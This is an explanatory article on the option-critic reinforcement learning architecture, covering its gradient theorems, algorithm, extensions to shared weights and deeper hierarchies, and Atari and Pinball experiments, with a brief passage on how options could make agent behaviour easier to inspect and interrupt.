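# The Option-Critic Architecture and Its Safety Extensions

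## What is an option, and why learn one?

The option-critic architecture is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced it as a way to learn options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as walking to a door. The program can choose among options much as it chooses among single actions. Until then, researchers mostly wrote such behaviours by hand, or ran a separate search for places worth reaching and trained one behaviour for each. Option-Critic learns them from the reward for the task itself. Other groups have since added penalties and limits to the method to try to make the learned behaviour safer.

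### Reward, value and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step, it observes a state s and picks an action a. The environment returns a numerical reward r and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). If that probability depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent picks actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

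The standard example is a small grid world that *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) used to present options and *The Option-Critic Architecture* used again. Walls divide the grid into four rooms, each with two one-cell-wide doorways to its neighbours. The states are the cells, and the four primitive actions are up, down, left and right. Each action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three directions. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell and 0 otherwise.

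The agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted return, the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes late reward count for less than early reward. Sutton and his co-authors set γ to 0.9 in the four rooms. At that rate a delay of ten steps cuts the worth of the goal to about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰).

The value of a state, V_π(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The action value Q_π(s,a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed as a. A recursive relation, the Bellman equation, connects the two:

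Q_π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_π(s′)

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. An agent that does not know P cannot compute this sum, but it can learn from single steps. It keeps an estimate V, takes a step, and compares the estimate it had with the one it could make a moment later. The gap is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

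δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the agent values a cell at 0.50 and the doorway next to it at 0.80, and steps from the cell into the doorway without reward. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.22, so the cell was better than the agent had estimated. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the cell rises to 0.522. Over many such steps, the higher estimates spread backwards from the goal through the grid, cell by cell.

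### Improving a policy by its gradient

One way to get a policy from value estimates is to take the action with the highest estimated value in every state. But a tiny change in an estimate can then change which action is chosen, and for some simple problems such methods never converge to any policy. The alternative is to give the policy its own adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and to move θ in the direction that raises the expected return, ρ.

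At first sight this looks hard. A change in θ alters what the agent does in each cell, but it also alters which cells the agent reaches, and that second effect depends on dynamics the agent does not know. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved in 1999 that the second effect needs no term of its own. Their policy gradient theorem is

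∂ρ/∂θ = Σ_s μ(s) Σ_a [∂π_θ(a|s)/∂θ] Q_π(s,a)

Here μ(s) is how often the agent visits s from its starting state, with later visits discounted. For each state and action, the formula multiplies the effect of a small change in θ on the action's probability by how good the action is. It then adds up these products, weighting each state by μ(s).

The proof is short enough to sketch. The value of a state is the sum over actions of π_θ(a|s) times Q_π(s,a), so differentiating it gives two terms. One is the term in the theorem. The other contains the derivative of Q_π(s,a), and by the Bellman equation that is just γ times the expected derivative of the *next* state's value, because neither the reward nor P depends on θ. The same step applies to the next state, and to the one after it. Unrolled over the whole future, what remains is the first term at every state the agent might visit, weighted by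 the discounted chance of being there. The agent produces roughly that weighting simply by acting, so it can estimate the gradient from experience. (Only roughly, since most implementations leave the discount out of the weighting. That biases the estimate, and the correction costs data.)

The gradient in the theorem depends on Q_π, which the agent doesn't know. The agent could use the return it received instead, but returns vary so much between attempts that learning is slow. The usual remedy is to learn a value function, the "critic", alongside the policy, the "actor". This is called an actor-critic method. Subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state from Q_π doesn't change the gradient, because the action probabilities in a state sum to one and their derivatives therefore sum to zero. Subtracting V_π(s) leaves the advantage, which is the action's value relative to the policy's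 average in that state, and usually makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. If the critic is accurate, the TD error δ equals the advantage on average, so a positive δ is a signal to make the last action more likely.

The 1999 paper proves convergence only to a policy that no small change can improve, which may not be the best policy. The proof also requires the critic to have a special form matched to the actor. That form may only be possible for critics that are linear in certain features, which would rule out most neural networks.

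### Behaviours that last

Nothing so far has any notion of a course of action. An agent crossing the four rooms chooses again at every cell. A person would think "through the east door, then south", and options give the agent choices of that size. An option ω has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- an intra-option policy π_ω(a|s), the rule by which the option picks primitive actions while it runs;
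- a termination function β_ω(s), the probability that the option stops on arriving in state s.

Sutton, Precup and Singh gave their agent eight options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's doorways. In the upper-left room, the intra-option policy for reaching the east doorway follows a shortest path there while keeping the risk of entering the other doorway low. The option's termination function is 0 inside the room and 1 at the doorways and everywhere else outside it. The option may start in any cell of the room or in the room's other doorway. A primitive action also fits the definition, as an option that stops after one step wherever it starts, so an agent can choose from both single steps and longer behaviours.

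A higher-level policy, the policy over options π_Ω(ω|s), picks an option. The agent follows that option's own policy until the termination function ends it, and then π_Ω picks again. This is call-and-return execution, and it closely resembles a program calling a subroutine. In the middle of the upper-left room, the agent may move right or down depending on which option is running, so an observer needs to know both the cell and the option to determine the probabilities of its actions.

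When π_Ω chooses an option, where the agent ends up still depends only on the current state and the option, but the time it takes varies, and discounting makes that time matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, a doorway's value is multiplied by 0.73 if the agent arrives after three steps and by 0.43 if it arrives after eight. A decision process with actions of varying duration is called a semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that any MDP together with any fixed set of options, each run to its end, is an SMDP. This follows almost directly from the definition. An SMDP needs states, actions, an expected discounted reward for each choice, and a joint distribution over where the choice leads and how long it takes. The MDP and each option's policy and termination function supply all of these.

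So the familiar value functions carry over. The option value is

Q_Ω(s,ω) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV_Ω(s′)]

where k is the number of steps the option lasts and s′ the state where it stops. V_Ω(s), the value of choosing an option afresh in s, is the average of Q_Ω(s,ω) over the options that π_Ω might pick. The usual planning and learning algorithms apply, with their convergence results. Those results do assume that the options stay put. If the options are themselves learning, the problem that π_Ω has to solve keeps changing underneath it.

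Options can speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues placed a goal in a doorway of the four rooms and ran value iteration, a planning method that applies the Bellman equation to every state in repeated sweeps. With primitive actions, the region of correct values grew by one cell per sweep, and most of the grid still had a value of zero after two sweeps. With the doorway options, two sweeps gave accurate values everywhere and a complete optimal plan.

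They said they chose that goal to suit the options. When they moved it to the middle of a room, planning with doorway options alone could never fully solve the task, because every option ends at a doorway. With primitive actions added back, a close approximation took four sweeps. Learning by trial and error gave similar results. Options got the agent to the goal much faster from the first attempt, but when the goal was mid-room, the agent restricted to doorway options did worst in the long run.

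Primitive actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, so options cannot raise the best achievable return, and a restricted set of them can lower it. Options can speed up learning when they suit the task, but Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) warn in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of methods for finding options, that a badly matched set can slow it down.

### Where options came from before 2016

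Someone has to supply the options, and in the four-rooms example the researchers did. They also showed how an agent could learn an option's policy once a person had chosen its subgoal. They assigned a value of 1 to stopping in the target doorway and 0 to leaving the room any other way, let the agent wander at random, and trained each of the eight policies on its own subgoal. The learned values reliably approached the correct ones. The paper set aside the question of where the subgoals should come from.

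Much of the work of the next fifteen years went into that question, and a popular answer was to look for bottlenecks, small sets of states through which the agent must pass to reach a larger region. McGovern and Barto proposed in 2001 to compare successful attempts at a task with failed ones. Their score for a state, its diverse density, is high if the state appears in the successes and stays out of the failures:

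DD(s) = Π_successes P(s in attempt) × Π_failures [1 − P(s in attempt)]

A doorway on the only route to the goal scores high on this measure. If the probabilities come from simple visit counts, a cell scores zero when even one successful attempt missed it. The method also needs attempts labelled as successes or failures. Q-Cut (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) doesn't need these labels. It treats states as the nodes of a graph, joins two nodes if the agent can step from one to the other, and looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates the start from the goal. In the four rooms, those links lie at the doorways. For each bottleneck, both methods then create an option that ends there and train its policy with a separate reward for arriving.

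Konidaris and Barto's skill chaining (2009) instead builds options backwards from the goal. The agent learns a first option that reaches the goal, then a second that reaches the region from which the first reliably succeeds, and so on until the chain covers the starting state. This suits continuous spaces better than a graph of cells does, but the agent needs some way of reaching the goal, by exploration or from demonstrations, before it can start the chain.

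Bacon and colleagues had two complaints about this tradition. First, searching for subgoals is partly a combinatorial problem and scales badly, and training a policy for each subgoal can, in the worst case, take as much data and computation as solving the whole task. That effort is worthwhile only if the agent reuses the options on later tasks. Klissarov and colleagues still list it as a common pitfall that discovering the hierarchy can take more resources than solving the problem without one. Second, an option with a private reward gets better at reaching its doorway whether or not that helps with the overall task, and its training uses no information about that task.

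Bacon and colleagues proposed that an agent discover options while it learns the task, rather than in a separate stage. The designer chooses only the number of options, say four or eight, and supplies no subgoals, demonstrations or additional tasks. The agent learns the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options together from the task reward, using extensions of the policy gradient theorem for the first two. Bacon and colleagues drop the initiation sets in the original definition of an option by assuming that every option can start in every state. They name this as perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work.

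### The attraction for safety

Options have advantages for someone worried about what a learning system might do. An ordinary policy is a single mapping from states to actions. With options, Sutton and colleagues write, multi-step actions are "no longer black boxes" but policies that one can examine and change. A designer could train one option more cautiously than the others. An overseer could forbid an option by removing states from its initiation set or by excluding it from the choices available to π_Ω, and could also interrupt it while it is running.

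The biggest reason to learn options may be that they can make an agent's behaviour easier to inspect. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot in a building. The forces at its joints mean little to an observer, but a person can follow and correct steps such as "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor". They add that not every method in this family produces interpretable behaviour.

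When a person writes options with a purpose in mind, much of this follows with little extra work, but it may not hold for options learned from reward. For example, forbidding the option that heads for the stairs protects the robot only if no other option goes there, and training only to maximize return doesn't ensure that.

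## How does Option-Critic learn all its parts from reward?

To improve an option from the task reward alone, the agent has to know how the return on the whole task would change if the option became slightly more likely to turn left in some cell, or to stop there. Bacon and colleagues derived a formula for each of these changes.

### Values for an agent in the middle of an option

Suppose the agent is in state s and option ω is running. The option value averages over the actions that the option might take:

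Q_Ω(s,ω) = Σ_a π_ω(a|s) Q_U(s,ω,a)

Q_U(s,ω,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now, with ω running, and then carries on as usual:

Q_U(s,ω,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) U(ω,s′)

This is the Bellman equation with a different quantity at the end. The agent enters s′ with ω still running, before it is settled whether ω stops. The value upon arrival, U, covers both possibilities:

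U(ω,s′) = (1 − β_ω(s′)) Q_Ω(s′,ω) + β_ω(s′) V_Ω(s′)

If the option continues, the agent's prospects are worth Q_Ω(s′,ω). If it stops, π_Ω picks again, and the prospects are worth V_Ω(s′).

For example, an agent with two options might enter s′ while running option 1. In s′, option 1 is worth 5 and option 2 is worth 7, π_Ω chooses each with probability 0.5, and option 1 stops with probability 0.5. Then V_Ω(s′) is the average of the two option values, 6, and the value upon arrival is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5.

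Q_Ω is the same option value that was defined earlier over all k steps an option runs. Writing it one step at a time lets the agent learn after every action, without waiting for the option to end.

The derivations also need to track where the agent goes. Since that depends on the running option as well as the state, Bacon and colleagues treat the pair (s,ω) as the state of a larger Markov chain. The probability of moving from one pair to the next is

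P(s′,ω′|s,ω) = Σ_a π_ω(a|s) P(s′|s,a) × { (1 − β_ω(s′)) I(ω′=ω) + β_ω(s′) π_Ω(ω′|s′) }

where I(ω′=ω) is 1 if the option stays the same and 0 otherwise. An option can follow itself in two ways, by continuing or by stopping and being the one that π_Ω picks again. In the example, option 1 is still running after arrival with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and option 2 has taken over with probability 0.25. Averaging 5 and 7 with those weights gives 5.5 again, so U is just the expected option value of the next pair.

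The chain is a tool for the proof. In 2011, Levy and Shimkin explicitly built the enlarged state space, with stopping as an extra action. Bacon and colleagues wanted to avoid this because the space is very large.

### The gradient for an option's actions

Let θ stand for the parameters of the intra-option policies. The aim is to find how the expected return from a starting state s₀ and starting option ω₀, which is Q_Ω(s₀,ω₀), changes with θ. Differentiating the first equation above with the product rule gives

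∂Q_Ω(s,ω)/∂θ = Σ_a [∂π_ω(a|s)/∂θ] Q_U(s,ω,a) + Σ_a π_ω(a|s) ∂Q_U(s,ω,a)/∂θ

The first sum is the immediate effect of choosing actions differently in s. The second is the effect on everything that follows. Since θ changes neither the reward function nor the dynamics of the environment, the derivative of Q_U comes entirely from U:

∂Q_U(s,ω,a)/∂θ = γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) ∂U(ω,s′)/∂θ

Now comes an assumption that matters later. If θ appears only in the intra-option policies, then β and π_Ω act as constants, and

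∂U(ω,s′)/∂θ = (1 − β_ω(s′)) ∂Q_Ω(s′,ω)/∂θ + β_ω(s′) Σ_ω′ π_Ω(ω′|s′) ∂Q_Ω(s′,ω′)/∂θ

The weights on the right are the chances of each option being the one that runs next. Put back into the first line, they combine with π_ω and P to form the transition probability of the chain:

∂Q_Ω(s,ω)/∂θ = Σ_a [∂π_ω(a|s)/∂θ] Q_U(s,ω,a) + γ Σ_{s′,ω′} P(s′,ω′|s,ω) ∂Q_Ω(s′,ω′)/∂θ

Unrolled over the future, as in the proof of the ordinary policy gradient theorem, this leaves the first term at every pair that the agent might visit. The result is the intra-option policy gradient theorem:

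∂Q_Ω(s₀,ω₀)/∂θ = Σ_{s,ω} μ_Ω(s,ω|s₀,ω₀) Σ_a [∂π_ω(a|s)/∂θ] Q_U(s,ω,a)

The weight μ_Ω(s,ω|s₀,ω₀) is Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t=s, ω_t=ω|s₀,ω₀), the discounted number of times the agent expects to be in s with ω running.

With a single option, this is the ordinary policy gradient theorem. When there are several, Q_U also includes the reward that the agent collects after ω stops and other options take over, so an option gets credit for leaving the agent in a useful state.

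### The gradient for stopping

Let ϑ stand for the parameters of the termination functions. These affect the return only when the agent arrives somewhere and the option either stops or continues, so the derivation starts from U. Rearranging its definition helps:

U(ω,s′) = Q_Ω(s′,ω) − β_ω(s′) A_Ω(s′,ω)

where A_Ω(s′,ω) = Q_Ω(s′,ω) − V_Ω(s′) is the option advantage, the gain from continuing over choosing afresh. A small rise in β moves that much probability from continuing, worth Q_Ω, to stopping, worth V_Ω. The return must therefore change by minus the advantage for each unit of β.

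In an ordinary actor-critic, the advantage appears because the designer subtracts V_π from the action value to reduce noise. In Option-Critic's termination gradient, it comes from the derivative itself. An agent arriving in a state either continues its current option or terminates it, so its expected value is an average of the values of those two outcomes, weighted by probabilities that sum to one. The derivative of that average with respect to the termination probability is the difference between the two values.

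A change in ϑ also affects later arrivals. Differentiating U in full gives

∂U(ω,s′)/∂ϑ = −[∂β_ω(s′)/∂ϑ] A_Ω(s′,ω) + (1 − β_ω(s′)) ∂Q_Ω(s′,ω)/∂ϑ + β_ω(s′) Σ_ω′ π_Ω(ω′|s′) ∂Q_Ω(s′,ω′)/∂ϑ

For whichever option ω′ runs next, ∂Q_Ω(s′,ω′)/∂ϑ is γ times the expected derivative of U at the following arrival, because neither the actions nor the reward function depend on ϑ. So the equation is recursive, like the one for θ, and it unrolls in the same way. (One line of the proof that Bacon and colleagues print leaves out the case where the option stops, but the next line restores it.) The result is the termination gradient theorem:

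∂U(ω₀,s₁)/∂ϑ = −Σ_{s′,ω} μ_Ω(s′,ω|s₁,ω₀) [∂β_ω(s′)/∂ϑ] A_Ω(s′,ω)

In the termination theorem, μ_Ω is shifted by one time step to Σ_t γᵗ P(s_{t+1}=s′, ω_t=ω|s₁,ω₀), which pairs each state with the option that brought the agent there. In the four rooms, suppose an option carries the agent into the east doorway and stops, and another option takes over. The agent takes its next action under the new option, so the intra-option theorem pairs the doorway with the new option. The termination theorem pairs the doorway with the old option because that was the option that had to stop or continue there. The sum starts at s₁ because an option that has just begun in s₀ can't stop until the agent reaches the next state.

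Because of the minus sign, the update makes stopping more likely when the running option has a negative advantage, meaning it is worth less than a fresh choice, and less likely when the option is worth more. Sutton, Precup and Singh had already proposed interrupting an option as soon as its value falls below V_Ω. With the termination gradient, the agent learns a gradual version of that rule.

### From the theorems to an algorithm

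The formulas require exact values and sums over every state and option, and the agent has neither. Algorithm 1 in *The Option-Critic Architecture* replaces the exact values with running estimates and the sums with single samples. In the simplest form of the algorithm, the agent keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state, option and action. It picks a first option, and each step then runs as follows.

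1. The agent draws an action a from π_ω(a|s), takes it, and observes the reward r and the new state s′.
2. The critic computes the TD error, δ = r + γ { (1 − β_ω(s′)) Q_Ω(s′,ω) + β_ω(s′) max_ω̄ Q_Ω(s′,ω̄) } − Q_U(s,ω,a), and adds αδ to Q_U(s,ω,a). If s′ ends the episode, the critic drops the term in γ.
3. The agent adjusts the intra-option policies: θ ← θ + α_θ [∂log π_ω(a|s)/∂θ] Q_U(s,ω,a).
4. It adjusts the termination functions: ϑ ← ϑ − α_ϑ [∂β_ω(s′)/∂ϑ] (Q_Ω(s′,ω) − V_Ω(s′)).
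5. The option stops with probability β_ω(s′). If it does, the agent picks a new one, usually the option with the highest value in s′ and occasionally a random one. Then s′ becomes the current state.

The critic's rule in line 2 is intra-option Q-learning, from the 1999 options paper. Its target is r + γU, except that the value of the best option replaces V_Ω, the average value over the options the agent might pick. The critic thus estimates the options' values for an agent that always chooses the best option after one stops, although the real agent sometimes picks at random to explore.

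Line 3 replaces the theorem's sum over actions with one sampled action. This works because ∂π/∂θ equals π times ∂log π/∂θ, and the agent draws each action with probability π. Over many visits, the sampled updates average out to the sum, but individual updates are noisy. If all returns are positive, line 3 raises the probability of whatever action the agent tries, and good actions come out ahead only because their updates are larger. In their Atari game experiments, Bacon and colleagues subtracted Q_Ω(s,ω) from Q_U, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. They report that this substantially improved performance and made the learned policies less deterministic.

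They also dropped the separate estimate of Q_U in those experiments, since learning both Q_U and Q_Ω wastes parameters and data. The critic's target already estimates Q_U for the action just taken, so the network only needs to output Q_Ω.

#### Two learning speeds

The step sizes α, α_θ and α_ϑ should differ. Both theorems use the values of the current options. If the options change faster than the critic can follow, the agent improves them using the values of older versions. Konda and Tsitsiklis analysed this problem for actor-critic methods in 2000, and Bacon and colleagues adopt their remedy of having the critic learn faster than the options. In a task where the agent steers a ball through a maze, they set the critic's step size to 0.01 and the other two to 0.001. They prove the gradient formulas but not that the system converges when all its parts learn at once.

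#### Any method for choosing options

The algorithm has no gradient step for π_Ω. Both derivations treat π_Ω as a set of fixed weights, so the theorems hold however the agent arrives at it. If the options change slowly, choosing among them is close to a semi-Markov decision problem, for which standard methods exist. Bacon and colleagues mention policy gradients over whole options, planning with a model of what each option does, and temporal-difference learning. Algorithm 1 uses the simplest approach, which is to derive π_Ω directly from the critic's values.

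### One update in numbers

In the earlier example, the agent has just entered s′ with option 1 running. We now also assume that it received a reward of 1 on the way and that γ = 0.9. Option 1 is worth 5 in s′ and option 2 is worth 7, so V_Ω = 6 and U = 5.5.

The critic's target is 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95. If the table entry for the action the agent took in s was 5, the TD error is 0.95, and a step size of 0.1 raises the entry to 5.095. Line 3 then makes that action more likely under option 1. The size of this update is proportional to 5.095 without a baseline, and to about 0.1 with a baseline of 5.

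For the termination function, the advantage of option 1 in s′ is 5 − 6 = −1. The usual way to keep β between 0 and 1 is to store an unrestricted number z, the logit, for each state and option and to set β = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of β with respect to z is then β(1 − β), which is 0.25 when β is 0.5. Line 4 gives

z ← z − α_ϑ × 0.25 × (−1) = z + 0.25 α_ϑ

so option 1 becomes a little more likely to stop in s′, where option 2 is better. The slope shrinks as β nears 0 or 1. At β = 0.99 it is about 0.01, and the same advantage would move the logit only a twenty-fifth as far.

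Every line of the example assumes that the agent chooses between the options with equal probability. The critic in Algorithm 1 would use the better option's value of 7 instead of 6, which gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If the agent also chose greedily, V_Ω would be 7 and the advantage of option 1 would be −2. When the agent always chooses greedily, no option can have a positive advantage. This is one cause of termination collapse, in which learned options drift towards lasting a single step.

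### What the derivation takes for granted

The theorems require intra-option policies and termination functions to be random and to vary smoothly with their parameters. The termination gradient could not adjust the hand-made doorway options, because they stop with probability 0 or 1.

Option-Critic assumes that every option can start in every state. This keeps V_Ω simple, because π_Ω can choose from all the options wherever one stops. Under mild conditions, it also ensures that the chain of state-option pairs settles into a single long-run distribution. If options could start only in some states, the designer would have to guarantee that another option could start wherever one stopped. Bacon and colleagues leave the exact condition for this, and the learning of initiation sets, to later work.

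The discount in μ_Ω multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ in both theorems, but Algorithm 1 omits it. With γ = 0.99, an update at step 100 should count for about 37 per cent of one at the start, but the algorithm gives it full weight. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, showed that several popular actor-critic methods omitted this factor, including some whose inventors had claimed their estimates were unbiased.

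One of his small examples shows the effect. An agent moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, whatever it does. At each position it outputs a number and loses reward equal to the squared gap between that number and its position. Its policy has a single parameter, the average output, which is the same at every position. Without discounting, the best value is 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the first few positions carry nearly all the weight, and the best value is about 0.01. The algorithms that kept γᵗ reached the lower value, while those without it stayed near 0.5.

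Thomas argued that methods without the factor come closer to maximising average reward per step, and he proved that they do exactly that under certain conditions. He advised against the unbiased versions unless the discounted return is what matters, because their updates shrink towards zero as an episode goes on, so most of the data has little effect. Bacon and colleagues also advised against the unbiased estimate for options, arguing that it needs too many samples and that the biased one worked well in their experiments. They describe the correction as γᵗ times the probability that the options have not stopped yet, but the theorem seems to require only γᵗ, because the chain already accounts for stopping.

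Later work suggests that omitting γᵗ can cause problems. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota, 2019) proves that the update without γᵗ need not be the gradient of any function, so the agent may not be optimizing any objective. It also constructs a problem in which this update, even with exact values and no sampling noise, drives the agent towards the worst possible policy, whether or not one discounts the reward. Option-Critic with one option is an ordinary actor-critic, so it has no general protection against such cases, though they may be rare in practice. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) cites evidence that restoring γᵗ can perform worse than the biased update. It proposes keeping the ordinary data and adding a term that corrects for the difference in weighting.

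### When the parts share weights

The step that treated β and π_Ω as constants is valid for a table, where each part has its own entries, but not for most neural networks. In the network that Bacon and colleagues trained on Atari games, the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options shared three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units. Only their output layers were separate. When the agent changes the shared weights to improve an option's actions, it also changes when the options stop, and the formula for θ does not include that effect.

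Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning*, repeated the derivation with a single set of parameters θ for the whole system. The product rule now yields more terms, because the derivatives of β and π_Ω no longer vanish. The recursion works as before, and at each step the contribution to the gradient is

Σ_a [∂π_ω(a|s)/∂θ] Q_U(s,ω,a) + γ β_ω(s′) Σ_ω′ [∂π_Ω(ω′|s′)/∂θ] Q_Ω(s′,ω′) − γ [∂β_ω(s′)/∂θ] A_Ω(s′,ω)

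The first and last terms match the gradients from the two theorems, apart from a factor γ that makes little difference when γ is near 1. The middle term trains the policy over options, and its weight β_ω(s′) is new. Where the running option is almost certain to continue, π_Ω is almost never used, so its choices there should hardly count. In the four rooms, π_Ω is therefore trained mostly where options tend to stop.

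Riemer and colleagues conclude that one cannot train π_Ω in isolation from the options beneath it. However, the β weight appears in the gradient for π_Ω even when the parameters are separate. An agent that updates π_Ω only when an option stops also gets this weighting on average, since stops occur with probability β. The mismatch arises in systems that train π_Ω by policy gradient at every step, as Riemer and colleagues' baseline does.

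They credit the joint gradient to Bacon's 2018 doctoral thesis, which contained it in nearly the same form, and to a more general theorem by Kostas, Nota and Thomas. Their contribution was to implement and test it. On seven Atari games, with eight options and ten runs per game, the joint update reached higher average scores after 25 million steps than the separate updates, for example 90.8 against 32.9 in Boxing. Both systems included a deliberation cost, a penalty for ending an option, to keep options from getting shorter.

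In another test, where this charge started at zero and rose in stages, the two systems did equally well at first, but their scores diverged as the options grew longer. That fits the theory, because if every option stops at every step, β is 1 and the new weight has no effect. However, the separate updates were a poor baseline. After 10 million steps in Tutankham, they averaged 1.6 and the joint update averaged 16.8, while earlier work had reported 108.3 for an agent with no options, in a somewhat different implementation. So the joint update is probably the better way to train long options in a shared network, but these scores are weak evidence for using long options at all.

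### More than two levels

A person crossing a building might plan by floors, then rooms, then steps, and one layer of options cannot represent all three levels. *Learning Abstract Options* (Riemer, Liu and Tesauro, 2018) extends both theorems to any number of levels N. With N = 1 the method is an ordinary actor-critic, and with N = 2 it is Option-Critic. With N = 3, the top policy picks a high-level option ω¹, a second policy picks a low-level option ω² given ω¹, and a third picks primitive actions given both.

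Each option has its own termination function, and an option can stop only if everything below it has already stopped. High-level options therefore last at least as long as the low-level options they run. For three levels, writing β¹ and β² for the termination probabilities of ω¹ and ω² in s′, the value upon arrival is

U = (1 − β²) Q_Ω(s′,ω¹,ω²) + β² (1 − β¹) Q_Ω(s′,ω¹) + β² β¹ V_Ω(s′)

Either nothing stops, or only the low-level option stops, or both do. The intra-option theorem keeps its form at every level, with the pair (s,ω) enlarged to include all the higher options that are running. The termination theorem changes more, and differentiating U shows how. For the high-level option, the derivative with respect to β¹ is

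−β² [Q_Ω(s′,ω¹) − V_Ω(s′)]

This is the familiar advantage, multiplied by the probability that the low-level option stops. If ω² stops on only one arrival in five, ω¹ gets the chance to stop on only one in five, and its update shrinks in proportion. For the low-level option, the derivative with respect to β² is

−[Q_Ω(s′,ω¹,ω²) − (1 − β¹) Q_Ω(s′,ω¹) − β¹ V_Ω(s′)]

Here the alternative to continuing ω² is a mixture of two cases. After ω² stops, the agent may pick another low-level option under the same ω¹, or ω¹ may also stop, letting the agent choose again at the top level. The general theorem repeats this pattern, with one factor of β for every level below a given option.

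With extra levels, the critic needs values for every combination of running options. The 2018 derivation also assumes separate parameters at every level, which is even less realistic in a deeper hierarchy. The 2019 work removed that assumption by extending the joint gradient to N levels, with one update rule in place of 2N − 1. Riemer and colleagues found in 2018 that three levels learned faster than two in a version of the four rooms where the goal moved every episode, and that a fourth level brought diminishing returns. In the 2019 tests on individual Atari games, three levels did no better than two within 60 million steps.

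## What has Option-Critic achieved in experiments?

People use Option-Critic's results to support three claims: options help an agent learn a task faster, options help it recover faster when the task changes, and a person can interpret the behaviours it learns. On speed, Bacon and colleagues claimed in 2016 only that an agent could learn options within a single task without being slowed down, which earlier methods had not achieved.

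### Learning a single task

In the four-rooms test, the goal was in the east doorway, between the two eastern rooms, and each episode began in a random cell. Each move had a 1/3 chance of failing, which sent the agent to a random empty cell next to it. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal, and the discount factor was 0.99.

Bacon and colleagues compared Option-Critic with an ordinary actor-critic and a SARSA agent, both of which had only primitive actions. SARSA is an older method that learns a value for each action and favours those with high values. Option-Critic learned at about the same rate as the other two over the first 1,000 episodes, averaged over 350 runs. Agents with more options tend to reach a fixed goal faster, but Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, got the same improvement when they forced every option to stop after one step.

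The second test was Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball through a maze of irregular obstacles. The state is continuous and consists of the ball's position and velocity. At each step the agent speeds the ball up or slows it down along one of two axes, for a penalty of 5, or does nothing, for a penalty of 1. Reaching the target gives a reward of 10,000. With two, three or four options, the agent had learned a nearly optimal set of options by 40 episodes. In skill chaining, an agent has to wait 10 episodes before it can use each new option. Bacon and colleagues don't discuss an agent without options on this maze, so the result is evidence that the method works with continuous states, but it doesn't show that the options helped.

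#### The deep network for Atari games

The Atari experiments required more changes, because the agent had to learn from images. The network takes the last four frames of the game as input, and all the options share its convolutional layers, which detect local patterns anywhere on the screen. Each option adds only an output layer for its action probabilities and a single unit for its termination probability, so eight options can use one set of learned visual features.

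The critic learns by experience replay, training on random samples of past steps, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a network that trains on them in order tends to fit recent steps and forget earlier ones. The gradients for the intra-option policies and termination functions assume that the current options produced the data, so the agent updates those parts only from the step it has just taken.

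Two further changes kept the options from settling on one action too early. The first was to subtract the option's value as a baseline. In Seaquest, which has 18 possible actions, options trained with this baseline spread their choices more widely.

The second was an entropy bonus. The entropy of an intra-option policy in a state is

H = −Σ_a π_ω(a|s) log π_ω(a|s)

With 18 actions, it ranges from 0, when the option always picks the same action, to about 2.9, when it picks all of them equally often. Bacon and colleagues added a term with weight 0.01 that penalised low entropy, because the policies had quickly become deterministic. They thought this was a general problem with policy gradients in deep networks. (They also put a margin of 0.01 into the termination update to stop options from shrinking.)

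"The Option-Critic Architecture" trained agents with eight options on four games, using the same settings for all four. Training ran for as many episodes as the original DQN, a deep network from 2013 that learns the values of single actions. Option-Critic scored higher than DQN on Asterix, Seaquest and Zaxxon, but not on Ms. Pacman.

These results were good evidence that options could be learned from pixels. They are weaker evidence that options caused the higher scores, since DQN also lacks Option-Critic's separate policy, baseline and entropy bonus. A fairer comparison would have used the same network with one option. The Tutankham scores from the later work on weight sharing, where an agent without options did far better, are another reason for caution.

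#### Continuous control

Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, came closer to that comparison. They combined Option-Critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one update, and called the result PPOC. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability when the agent collected the data. It then maximises the average of

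min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the action's advantage and clip holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a good action earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. The agent can therefore make several passes over the same data without wrecking its policy.

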